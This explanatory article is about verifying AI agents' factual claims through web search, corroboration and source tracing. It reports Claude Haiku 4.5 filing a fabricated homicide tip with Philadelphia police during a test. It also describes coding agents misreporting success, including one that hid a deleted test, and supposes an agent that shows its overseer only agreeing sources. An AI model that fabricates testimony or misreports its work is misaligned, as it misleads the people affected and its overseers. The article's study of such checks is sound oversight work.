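# Verifying an AI agent's factual claims when no authoritative record exists

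## What it means to check a claim that no record settles

AI agents are programs, built on language models, that carry out tasks in many steps without a person directing each one. They browse websites, write to suppliers, fill in forms and change code, and they report what they find. Anyone with access to the right database can check some of these reports, but many concern events, people and conditions that no database covers, so whoever receives them needs other grounds for believing or disbelieving them. Checking matters because AI models sometimes state false information as if it were true, as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges on its Transparency Hub. Researchers have proposed several ways of checking such claims, from web searches to staged arguments between two AI systems, and they disagree about how far to trust each one.

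### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test run by Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia Police Department an invented eyewitness account of an unsolved killing. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one of those pages was on the department's public site for tips on open homicide cases. The model wrote in the page's form that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" around a street the page named, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Anthropic had instructed it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out submitting a form.

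This may be the first time an AI system has sent false information to a law-enforcement agency, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), a bdnews24 report that draws on the BBC.

Nobody noticed the false tip for ten weeks. Anthropic began reviewing old test transcripts in July, but it started with its cybersecurity tests and left the scenarios it considered lower-risk until last, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It found the tip in its own logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department found the submission in its tip records only after that, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the form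 submissions among several kinds of unintended behaviour with "minimal real-world impact". That is a fair description of what happened, but it isn't evidence that anyone can recognise a false tip, because the police have not explained why this one went to spam and no detective assessed the story.

Suppose a detective had opened the tip the next morning. No register records who walked down which street, so the detective could not have looked the sighting up. Camera footage would have been little help, since the tip gave no hour and no detail of the person. Two things might have looked odd. The model had asked the police to contact it but left the name and contact fields empty. It had also written of someone matching "the description", although the web page gave no description of the perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) relates that Anthropic pointed out the missing description in its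 report. Both are reasons for suspicion, but neither is decisive, because a frightened witness may leave out a name, and a real witness may have heard a description from a neighbour or the news.

Evidence about the author exposed the tip. Anthropic's logs showed that the text came from a language model going through random web pages. The model had never been on the street, so it could not have seen anyone there.

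The logs removed any reason to believe the sighting, but they did not show that it was false. The tip was so vague that it could be true by luck. If the police have a description of a suspect, somebody who fits it may well have been near that street around that time.

### Content and basis

So a factual claim has two parts that an investigator can examine separately. The content is what the speaker asserts about the world, in this case that a person of a certain description was in a certain area. The basis is how the speaker could have come to know it, in this case supposedly by seeing the person and remembering. The logs refuted the basis but gave no evidence about whether the content was true.

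The police department's complaint was also about the claim's basis. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), in The Straits Times, quotes the department's statement objecting to "fabricated information as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". Calling a story fabricated describes where it came from and, strictly speaking, leaves open whether it happens to be true.

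Anthropic's explanation concerns the model's intent. The company wrote that the model "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it added that further analysis might change its view. This may well be correct, and it matters a good deal for deciding how to retrain the model, but it makes no difference to the recipient. As Novaknown points out, example content and testimony cannot be told apart in a tip box. A lie, a placeholder and an honest mistake can be worded identically, so a method that had to establish the speaker's motives before assessing the statement would be of little use to the recipient.

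The police had the tip, but Anthropic had the logs. The department could not have asked for them because it did not know that an AI company was involved, so it depended on Anthropic to search its own files and disclose what it found. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it, and a dishonest operator could have done neither. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, whom Bot Mutiny quotes, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said that it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

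### When a record settles the question

Some claims that agents make at work are easy to check. Suppose an agent that handles orders for a shop reports, "Order 4471 has shipped." Its overseer, the person or system that must decide whether to accept what the agent says, can look up the order's status in the shop's database. The database is an authoritative record, meaning a source that the parties accept as settling a question. A land registry is another example, because it settles who owns a house.

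Such a record can be wrong. A clerk may have marked the order as shipped while the parcel was still on the loading dock. It is still authoritative because the shop, the customer and the carrier have agreed to go by it, and to correct the entry if it turns out to be wrong. An overseer who has the record hardly needs to ask what the agent based its claim on, because checking the entry gives the same result whether the agent read the database or guessed.

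Claims about computer code can often be checked this way too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them. In one, the agent said it had converted a program's integration tests (automated checks that the program's parts work together), but it had deleted a test that it failed to convert. Anyone can see that the test is gone by comparing the code before and after. The session transcript also contained the agent's reasoning, in which it noted the deletion before leaving it out of the summary.

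Figures like that 2% can be measured only when there is something to compare the agent's words with. Simulated tests have a similar advantage, because the designer decides what is true in the simulation. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including claims to have finished a task that was not done. Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, on seven of the eight. This is an encouraging result about the model's general habits, but an overseer can't use it to determine whether a particular statement about a real place is true, and nobody can count the false statements about real places without first identifying them.

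### The flooded warehouse

Suppose a company's purchasing agent buys parts from an outside supplier, and a delivery doesn't arrive. The agent writes to its overseer, "The supplier's warehouse flooded last night," and asks for permission to buy the same parts elsewhere at a higher price.

No database settles this, and the overseer has to answer the agent today. An insurer may write a report in a month. The supplier's managers already know what happened, but they have a motive to blame a flood rather than say they missed a deadline, and the buyer has never agreed to take their word as final.

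Asking about the basis helps, because the agent could have arrived at that sentence in several quite different ways:

- The supplier sent an email about a flood.
- A local news site reported one.
- The agent saw a storm warning, got no reply from the supplier and put the two together.
- The reporting form had a box for the reason for the delay, and the agent filled it with something plausible.

The last of these is the Philadelphia tip over again. An overseer who can read the agent's logs may be able to tell which it was, and the answer matters because it changes how much the report is worth as evidence. Probability theory makes this exact. The odds of a flood, once the overseer has heard the report, are

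odds after the report = odds before × P(report | flood) ÷ P(report | no flood)

where P(report | flood) is the probability that the agent would report a flood if there had been one, and P(report | no flood) the probability that it would do so if there had not.

Suppose this warehouse floods one night in a thousand. An agent that reads the supplier's mail reports 90% of real floods and wrongly reports a flood on one dry night in a thousand. The ratio of these two rates is 900, so a report raises the probability of a flood from 0.1% to about 47%. A flood is then much more likely than before, but still slightly less likely than not. If the agent merely fills in boxes, it would write the same report whether or not the warehouse had flooded, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.1%.

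No overseer has these figures in practice. The formula is useful mainly for the question it suggests: would the agent have said this anyway?

Examining the basis for a claim is better for discrediting it than for confirming it. If the logs contain no email, news page or storm warning, the agent's report of a flood is worthless as evidence, even though the warehouse may have flooded. If the logs do contain an email from the supplier, the overseer learns that the supplier reported a flood, but still doesn't know whether the supplier was right. Someone eventually has to look for evidence about the flood itself.

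### Three verdicts

The verdict on a claim is "supported" if the evidence favours its being true, "contradicted" if the evidence favours its being false, and "undecided" if the evidence fits both. Take the claim that a warehouse has flooded. A photograph from this morning of water standing between the shelves would support it, if genuine. A carrier's scan showing that goods left the building at six o'clock as usual would count heavily against it. A report of heavy rain in the district would leave it undecided, since most warehouses stay dry in most storms.

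A checker judges the claim's content and its basis separately. In the Philadelphia case, the basis was contradicted and the content was undecided. In the warehouse case, an email in the logs would support the basis by showing that the agent did hear the claim from the supplier, but the content could still be supported, contradicted or undecided.

The third verdict, "undecided", is useful even though the overseer must eventually either approve the purchase or not. Without it, the overseer has to treat undecided claims as either contradicted or supported. Treating them all as contradicted means ignoring accurate warnings, so the production line runs out of parts and stops. Treating them all as supported is worse in the long run, at least where developers use the verdicts to train the agent, because training then rewards the agent for any story that nobody can check. An "undecided" verdict lets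 the overseer choose an action that fits the uncertainty, such as buying enough parts for two days and telephoning the supplier's neighbours.

### Five proposals and what divides them

There are five main proposals for deciding claims like this one. Retrieval cross-checking searches outside documents, such as local news and weather reports, for evidence for or against the flood. Corroboration requires support from other sources that did not get the story from the first one. A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to related questions agree with one another, without using outside evidence. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The fifth proposal relies on independent records of the event, written by a party that neither the agent nor its operator controls, such as a carrier whose driver noted that the loading bay was closed.

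Whether these methods work depends largely on three disputed questions. One is whether sources that agree are independent. Two newspapers and a trade newsletter may all have taken their reports of the flood from the same press release, and language models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. In either case, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

People also disagree about how reliable the judge is. Debate needs someone to pick a winner, and even a web search needs a person or a model to decide whether a document bears on the claim. That judge cannot look up the answer either, because the procedure is needed only when no record settles the claim.

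The last dispute is over which claims no method can check. Somebody could in principle check a claim about a flood by driving out to look for stained walls and asking for repair bills, but a stranger who walked down a street in Philadelphia one evening may have left no trace.

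## The case for searching the open web for evidence

An overseer who doubts an agent's claim that a warehouse flooded can often check it online. A flood that stops deliveries usually leaves traces there, such as a rainfall reading from the nearest weather station, a road closure on the council's website, a neighbour's photograph or a paragraph in the local paper. Most events that matter to anyone leave similar traces. Some web pages are machine-written or planted, but most people who write about a flood have never heard of the agent and have nothing to gain by supporting its claim.

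Retrieval cross-checking looks for such traces. It provides evidence about the flood itself, which the agent's logs cannot do, and it works for outsiders who have no access to the logs, like the police in Philadelphia. It also produces a list of pages that an overseer can open if they distrust the verdict. A program can run the search for every report an agent files, while a human researcher would have time to check only a few.

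A model that checks claims without searching can accept most of the unsupported ones. In *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, checked long AI-written answers from memory and accepted 90% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported. After being trained to search when unsure, the same model accepted 36%.

### From a report to a verdict

Suppose the purchasing agent writes, "Harlow Fasteners' main warehouse flooded last night. This is a disaster for us, and the road to it is still shut." The checker first splits the message into single claims, because a sentence that states two facts can be half right. It then restores the context each claim lost in the split. "The road to it is still shut" is useless as a search query, so the checker adds the name of the road, the town and the date. Finally, it drops any claim that evidence could not support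 or refute, in this case "This is a disaster for us."

Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, did this part by hand for 1,337 claims from news stories written by language models. They threw out remarks like "Sabalenka had a great match" and kept sentences that named the players, the tournament, the arena and the date.

For each remaining claim, the checker writes one or more search queries, reads the results and returns a verdict. It may read only the short extracts that the search engine displays, or open the pages themselves. It then combines the verdicts into a score for the whole text, such as the share of claims with support. Developers use these scores to compare models, but an overseer checking a single delivery can ignore them.

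*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that splitting a sentence can also change its meaning or remove information the checker needs. If the agent wrote "The supplier says its warehouse flooded", a careless split yields "The warehouse flooded", which the agent never said. ElementCheck considers the whole sentence and examines its parts separately only when the sentence is complicated. On 2,468 sentences that both methods had covered, it averaged 57% accuracy across the three verdicts "support", "refute" and "not enough information", compared with 52% for VeriScore, an earlier pipeline that splits everything.

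In a test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, caught fewer unsupported sentences when it was given more to read. It caught 16% using the top ten search results, 11% using twenty, and 9% using passages from full web pages, perhaps because the extra text was mostly irrelevant. A second search, aimed only at the parts of a sentence that were still unresolved, raised the figure to 52%. However, the model also wrongly rejected a few more sentences, recognising 89% of the supported ones, down from 95%.

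### From fixed steps to trained searchers

If the choice of query matters that much, a fixed routine is a poor way to search. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, used one. Zheng and colleagues count up to 13 calls for a single claim: two to a language model to make the claim self-contained and test its relevance, five to write queries, five to Google and one for the verdict. In their tests, SAFE made about 107 searches per answer. It checked each claim separately, so ten claims about one company could lead to ten rounds of searches.

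EAVer, published in September 2026, is a single model trained to run the whole verification process. It groups claims about the same person, company or event and rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If it rates every claim in a group high, it gives its verdicts from memory. Otherwise it searches the web, writes a short note on what it found, and reuses the note for the other claims in the group. It was trained on 1,447 worked examples that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with access to the correct labels.

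The usual measure of such systems is macro-F1. For each verdict,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

where precision is how often the checker is right when it returns that verdict, and recall is the share of the claims deserving the verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average over all the verdicts, so a checker cannot score well by always returning the commonest one. On two collections of claims EAVer scored 73% and 74%, and SAFE 63% and 62%. EAVer needed about three searches per answer.

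That is a large saving, and it makes checking every report an agent files look affordable. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72% on the second collection without searching, so many of the claims there must be about things a large model read about in training, which would not include last night's flood.

EAVer's confidence is also an inconsistent guide to when it needs help. In the first collection, its verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 80% of low-confidence claims and only 67% of those in between. Zheng and colleagues give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". Pages on the subject mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, so the year is easy to misread. Low-confidence claims often contain unusual names, which make queries precise. This helps anyone checking on a small supplier, provided that some page mentions it.

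*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, used a freer design. It trained Qwen3-8B to decide at every step whether to reason further, run a search, open a page or stop with a verdict. The model can use its tools up to 30 times and averages about nine. It can return "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information", whereas EAVer has only "supported" and "unsupported". The search tool withheld pages dated after the claim. It also blocked more than two dozen fact-checking sites so that the model could not copy a professional's conclusion.

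Across six collections of claims, OpenFC averaged 70% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 63%, compared with 65% and 54% for GPT-5.4 using its provider's own web search. Almost all of this lead came from three collections whose training portions OpenFC had learned from. Its accuracy averaged 84% on those, compared with 74% for GPT-5.4. On the other three, OpenFC averaged 57% and GPT-5.4 56%. GPT-5.4's scores there may be inflated, because fact-checking sites were blocked only for systems that used the researchers' own search tool. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of what OpenFC learned was how to handle particular kinds of claim.

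An overseer should worry more that OpenFC seldom returned "not enough information" when that was the right answer. It did so in 11% of such cases in AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, and in 6% in a collection of climate claims. The rates were higher for health claims (40%) and for a set of recent claims on mixed subjects (54%). Only 282 of the 4,361 training examples in the first stage had this verdict, so the researchers gave such examples extra weight in the second stage. A checker that returns this verdict too rarely is liable to give a firm answer about the warehouse when it should return "undecided".

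### When people have already done the checking

The strongest result for retrieval comes from political fact-checking. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study, led by Matthew DeVerna, that tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated each claim on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and the models had to predict the rating. From memory, they reached a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Extra reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search moderately improved the scores of OpenAI's models, but Google's models rarely found useful sources.

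The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the summaries most relevant to the claim. The best combination's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

DeVerna's team concluded that the models' main weakness is access to the right information, not their reasoning about it. That is encouraging for retrieval, because people can improve access by building better collections and search tools for models to use.

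The models had to predict PolitiFact's ratings, but the summaries they were given came from the articles in which PolitiFact had explained those ratings. Journalists had already done the research and reached a conclusion, and the model had to find that conclusion and place it on the scale. PolitiFact's archive served as the record, as the shop's database did for order 4471. The study is good evidence that a language model can use a record that people have already made, but weak evidence about claims that nobody has looked into.

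As a rough comparison, OpenFC reached a macro-F1 of 0.52 on AVeriTeC with the fact-checking sites blocked. The claims and labels differ between this test and the curated one, so the gap between 0.52 and 0.90 can't all be attributed to the human record. The overseer's situation is closer to the blocked test, because no journalist will have investigated Harlow Fasteners by tomorrow morning.

### Local news, fresh news and medical advice

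How well a model can check a claim from memory depends heavily on how much has been written about the subject. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o check, from memory, claims it had generated from news stories. It failed on 39% of the claims from national and international stories and 80% of those from local ones, such as a claim about a free rave in a park in Watertown, Massachusetts. Failures included giving no verdict or giving the right verdict for a wrong reason. The models did better on lasting facts, such as a tennis player's nationality, than on events, such as where a particular match took place.

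Yao and colleagues propose that this is because national news and lasting facts appear more often in the text models learn from. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones surely do better. But the imbalance will remain, because the web also has far more pages about the Olympics than about a rave in Watertown.

Adding web search to GPT-4o had mixed results. Over 697 claims, the share with no verdict fell from 45% to 16%, while correct verdicts rose from 49% to 69% and wrong verdicts from 4.7% to 13%. The gains were all on false claims. The model judged 87% of true claims correctly from memory, but only 67% with search results. Irrelevant results led to 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts it gave with search.

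The search returned nothing for 114 of the claims, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them and got 64 right. This accuracy doesn't necessarily show skill, because about three quarters of the claims in the study were false, so a model that treats "no results" as "false" will do well there. The same habit would produce mostly errors on an honest agent's reports about small local events.

The pipeline missed most factual errors in a test on medicine, even though medicine should be easier given how much doctors publish. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested it on AI-written answers to questions about mental health and pregnancy. Five clinicians had reviewed 225 suspect sentences from those answers and confirmed factual errors in 86. With GPT-5.4 as the judge and the best of four methods for searching 30 million medical passages,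 the pipeline caught 22 of the 86, or 26%. Using live Google search instead lowered this to 17%. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high used eight times as many tokens and caught no more errors. Mistral Small 3, an older and smaller model, caught 35%, but its reasoning was sound in only 64% of cases, and Huang and colleagues attributed its success mostly to lucky guesses.

They also sorted the failures into types: a retrieved passage can be about the wrong drug or condition, describe a different group of patients, come from an unreliable source, mention the topic without affirming or denying anything, or break off in the wrong place. Only 14.5% of the passages from the best search method had none of these faults, and only 27% matched the scope of the claim exactly. Even a relevant passage may need interpretation. If the claim is that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every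 six hours and the passage gives a dose per kilogram of body weight, the checker has to assume a weight to compare the two.

The judge can also fail by ignoring a relevant passage, misreading a term, inferring too much or overstating its certainty. GPT-5.4 avoided all of these faults in 89% of cases, so it mostly reasoned well about passages that lacked the information needed to answer the question.

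Huang and colleagues ran the same pipeline on four older collections of medical and scientific claims. For these, they could match titles to estimate how many of the documents people had originally used as evidence were in the 30 million passages.

| Collection of claims | Original evidence documents present | Errors the pipeline caught |
|---|---|---|
| CovidFact | 14% | 34% |
| HealthVer | 42% | 38% |
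| SciFact-Open | 81% | 79% |
| SciFact | 90% | 81% |

Four collections is a small sample, and they differ in other ways, including how hard the claims are. But the pattern fits the Stanford result. Retrieval works well when a relevant document exists and the checker can access it.

### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing can be evidence against a claim. Yao and colleagues had a model write stories, one of which reported a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. News outlets would widely report a real eruption there within the hour, so if a search finds no mention of one, the story is almost certainly false.

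For the warehouse, by contrast, suppose that one flood in five is mentioned online. A search would then find nothing 80% of the time if there had been a flood and almost always if there had not, so an empty search lowers the odds of a flood by a fifth. With the figures used earlier, an overseer who put the probability at 47% after hearing from the agent should lower it to about 42%. An empty search changes nothing in the case of the stranger on the street in Philadelphia, who would not have appeared online in any case.

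Scoring rules seldom make such distinctions. They treat silence the same way for every claim, and different researchers have chosen different ways.

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) counts claims that the evidence does not decide separately from claims that it refutes. Saeed and Razniewski had the model gpt-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked the claims in a random sample against Wikipedia. Where Wikipedia had an article on the subject, 68.4% of the claims were "supported", 1.2% "refuted" and 30.5% "insufficient", meaning that the evidence did not decide them. For the same articles, the "true rate", which is the supported share of all claims, is 68.4%, while "precision", which leaves out the insufficient claims, is 97.1%.

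Searches more often found too little evidence to judge a claim as the subjects became more obscure. The model chose new subjects by following links from its earlier articles, and the "insufficient" share rose from 4% one link away from the starting point to 43% six links away. The refuted share never rose above 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the problem is thin coverage, not falsehood. They may be right, but the figures don't establish it. The web is also less likely to contain a page that contradicts a false claim about an obscure subject, so the refuted share would be low whether the undecided claims were mostly true or mostly invented.

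News fact-checking has a different convention. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked specialists with fact-checking experience to set the standard for judging AI answers about politics and current events. Under their rule, a claim is "false" only if evidence clearly contradicts it. Everything else counts as "true", including ambiguous claims and matters of legitimate disagreement. By this standard, 0.85% of the claims in an average GPT-5.5 answer were false, compared with 4.3% in an average Claude Opus 4.7 answer. The rule protects writers from accusations that nobody can back up, which is reasonable for journalism. But the percentages measure only how often the judge marked a claim as clearly contradicted, so a fabricated sighting that no page mentions would count as true.

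Even with the rule, the specialists agreed only moderately, at 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. They mostly disagreed about how strictly to apply it.

Someone who wants to catch more errors might also treat a lack of evidence as a sign of error. When Huang and colleagues counted "no evidence" verdicts along with "refuted" ones, the pipeline caught 42% of the clinicians' errors instead of 26%, but the share of its alarms that were justified fell from 56% to 47%.

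An example with round numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an agent's report contains 100 claims, and the checker finds evidence supporting 70, evidence contradicting 5 and no evidence either way on the other 25.

| Treatment of the 25 claims without evidence | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as false | 70 ÷ 100 | 70% |
| Count them as true | 95 ÷ 100 | 95% |
| Leave them out | 70 ÷ 75 | 93% |

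If the checker's other verdicts are all correct, between 70% and 95% of the claims are true, and the search results don't narrow that range.

The rules also reward different behaviour. Suppose the agent replaces its 5 contradicted claims with 5 inventions that no web page mentions. The report is no more truthful, but its score rises to 100% under the second and third rules. Under the first rule it stays at 70%, but an agent trained on that score would score higher by leaving out the 25 claims without evidence, even if they are accurate reports of small local events. Developers can avoid part of this problem by publishing the three counts, 70, 5 and 25, from which anyone can calculate the score they prefer.

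## The case for requiring agreement between independent sources

Suppose the search does find that, by nine in the morning, the local paper, a trade newsletter and a haulage firm's page have all reported a flood at Harlow Fasteners' warehouse. None is very reliable. The paper gets street names wrong, the newsletter prints rumours, and the haulier may be making excuses for a late lorry. The overseer could still be almost certain of the flood, provided that the three reports came about separately. Corroboration is useful because it doesn't require a trustworthy source, only several independent ones that are each somewhat informative.

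### Agreement among unreliable witnesses

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis made this argument in 1946, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes. He considered several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may prove little, but a false witness could have told any of a vast number of stories, so "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". Lewis compared this improbability to that of drawing repeatedly from a huge lot of marbles and getting the only white one every time.

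We can quantify this with the odds formula used earlier for the agent's report. Suppose it has rained for a week and the river is high, so the overseer starts with a 20% probability of a flood, compared with one in a thousand on an ordinary night. Each source reports a flood with probability 0.8 if there was one and 0.1 if there wasn't. The starting odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and each report of a flood multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8.

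| Independent reports of a flood | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 20% |
| One | 0.25 × 8 = 2 | 67% |
| Two | 2 × 8 = 16 | 94% |
| Three | 16 × 8 = 128 | 99% |

Weaker sources can provide equally strong evidence if there are more of them. If each source reports 40% of real floods and wrongly reports one on 20% of dry nights, a single report doubles the odds that there was a flood. Nine independent reports multiply those odds by 512, the same as three reports from the better sources.

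Multiplying in this way assumes conditional independence. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, explains this as the requirement that nothing directly influences a report except the fact it is about. The paper and the newsletter will tend to report floods on the same days, because a real flood causes both reports. But once the overseer knows whether there was a flood, learning what the paper printed must not help predict what the newsletter printed.

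### When one source copies another

If the newsletter always reprints the paper's flood stories, it would have repeated this one whether or not there was a flood. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 1, and the probability of a flood stays at 67%.

Usually the overseer doesn't know whether the newsletter copied. Suppose it copies the paper with probability c and otherwise does its own reporting. Its report then multiplies the odds by

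[c + (1 − c) × 0.8] ÷ [c + (1 − c) × 0.1]

If it copies half the time, this is 0.9 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.6, which takes the odds from 2 to 3.3.

| How often the second source copies | Probability of a flood after both reports |
|---|---|
| Never | 94% |
| A quarter of the time | 84% |
| Half the time | 77% |
| Three quarters of the time | 71% |
| Always | 67% |

Olsson correctly notes that a tiny influence of one report on another weakens the effect of agreement without cancelling it, but the influence has to be tiny compared with the sources' error rate. An independent newsletter repeats a false flood story only 10% of the time, so even occasional copying soon becomes the main way for a false story to gain a second source. Copying 1% of the time does almost no harm, but copying 25% of the time removes more than a third of what the second report would have added.

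A similar formula applies to numerical estimates, such as the depth of the water. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites it from earlier work on combining forecasts. If k estimates have normally distributed errors with equal variance and correlation ρ, they are equivalent to k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent estimates. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above two.

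### When a source says nothing

The same arithmetic applies when a source could have reported a flood and didn't. In the example, a source stays silent with probability 0.2 if the warehouse flooded and 0.9 if it stayed dry. The ratio is 0.22, so one silent source lowers the overseer's probability of a flood from 20% to about 5%. If the paper reports a flood and an independent newsletter doesn't, the probability is 31%.

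As with the eruption in Massachusetts, the lack of a report is strong evidence against the claim here because the source would probably have reported the event. For example, a council that publishes every call to its flood line within the hour would probably have done so. But if a weekly paper goes to press on Thursday, the lack of a report on Tuesday means almost nothing. The supplier's own website may never mention the event, since firms seldom publicize their problems. Missing evidence therefore counts against a claim to the extent that the source would have known about the event and would have published it by now somewhere that someone has checked.

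Overseers also need to know which sources were silent, because an agent can otherwise make agreement look stronger than it is. The nine weak reports above, on their own, raise the probability of a flood from 20% to 99%. Suppose the agent had consulted thirty such sources, and the other 21 said nothing about a flood. Each silence multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. All thirty together multiply them by about 1.2, so the probability rises only to 23%. An agent that keeps searching until it has nine agreeing pages, then shows its overseer only those nine, can mislead the overseer even if it describes every page accurately. The overseer should therefore also ask for a list of all the places the agent searched.

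### What agreement cannot do by itself

Lewis's argument requires each witness to have at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour, a later philosopher who held that beliefs are justified by fitting together, denied in 1985 that this condition was necessary. In his view, enough agreement among independent witnesses would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if no single report deserved any belief.

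A worthless witness is as likely to report a flood when there was none as when there was one, so each report multiplies the odds of a flood by 1, and any number of such reports leaves the odds unchanged. Michael Huemer gave the first proof along these lines in 1997, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Olsson gave a more general one in 2002. An overseer therefore gains nothing from ten agents who would each report a flood whatever had happened.

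*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) partially defends BonJour by showing that these proofs don't apply when the witnesses also agree on incidental details. If two people both mention a blue forklift floating by the north door, chance is a poor explanation, for Lewis's reason about the marbles, but copying is an excellent one. Shared details are often the first sign of a shared origin, and they are strong evidence of truth only after the overseer has ruled that out.

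A harder result concerns witnesses who are both independent and credible. It is tempting to think that, other things being equal, the better their reports fit together, the more probable the whole story. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that no way of ranking stories by how well they fit together can guarantee this. In their model, a separate source reports each part of a story. The reliability r of a source is 1 minus the ratio of its false-report rate to its true-report rate, so r is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for a worthless one. For a story in two parts,

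P(both true, given both reports) = a₀ ÷ [a₀ + a₁(1 − r) + a₂(1 − r)²]

where a₀, a₁ and a₂ are the probabilities, before any report, that none, one or both of the parts are false. They compare two stories.

| | Both parts true | One false | Both false | After reports, r = 0.9 | After reports, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely connected story | 20% | 70% | 10% | 74% | 35% |
| Tightly connected story | 10% | 10% | 80% | 85% | 29% |

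The parts of the tightly connected story are usually either all true or all false, so most people would call it the more coherent story. It is also more probable than the other story when the sources are good, but less probable when they are poor. Ranking the other story as more coherent would fail with good sources, since that story is then the less probable one. The different starting probabilities don't explain the reversal, because Bovens and Hartmann find it again in two three-part stories that both start at 5%. Olsson later proved a related result for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing.

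In response, some philosophers dispute which other things ought to be equal in the comparison. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set of reports is usually, but not always, the more probable one, which makes coherence a fair rule of thumb. The impossibility results do not affect the warehouse calculation, because it explicitly uses the starting probability and the sources' reliability. They do count against any checker that scores how well reports fit together and ignores who made them.

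### Tracing a report to its origin

All of this leaves the overseer needing to know where each report came from, and journalists have long had the same problem. Under the two-source rule, a newsroom waits for a second source before it publishes. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, stress that the rule counts independent sources and not publications. They classified 150 pairs of articles that their software had matched as near-copies from different outlets, with an AI assistant drafting the labels:

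- 52 pairs carried the same news-agency story.
- 40 came from titles under one owner.
- 22 were licensed material, such as syndicated columns.
- 8 reproduced one press release, and 1 was an aggregator's copy.
- 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages.

A journalist can recognise most of these relationships from agency credits, ownership registers, publication times, and quotations or mistakes that two articles share. Comparing the texts alone would miss some of them. For example, if the paper and the newsletter each phoned Harlow's spokesman and wrote separate articles, the overseer would still have only one source for the flood, the supplier itself.

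Developers have started to automate this kind of tracing. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to judge whether the pages cited for an answer lead back to at least two separate "evidence roots". Many correct answers fail this test. For research papers, *AutoVerifier* (2026) rates the independence of sources as high, medium or low based on shared authors, shared institutions and how closely they cite one another. This method needs bibliographic records, which a haulier's web page doesn't have.

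Intelligence services grade the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of its information, a distinction that a count of sources misses. Under the Admiralty Code, which NATO forces use, an analyst gives the source a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the information a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the analyst cannot judge. Because the grades are separate, the analyst can doubt an implausible report from a reliable source and accept a true one from an unreliable source. The analyst needs the source's track record to assign a letter, and some assurance that the confirming sources are independent to assign a 1. The Philadelphia tip would have been graded F6, because the sender was unknown and nothing confirmed the information.

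### Detecting copies by shared mistakes

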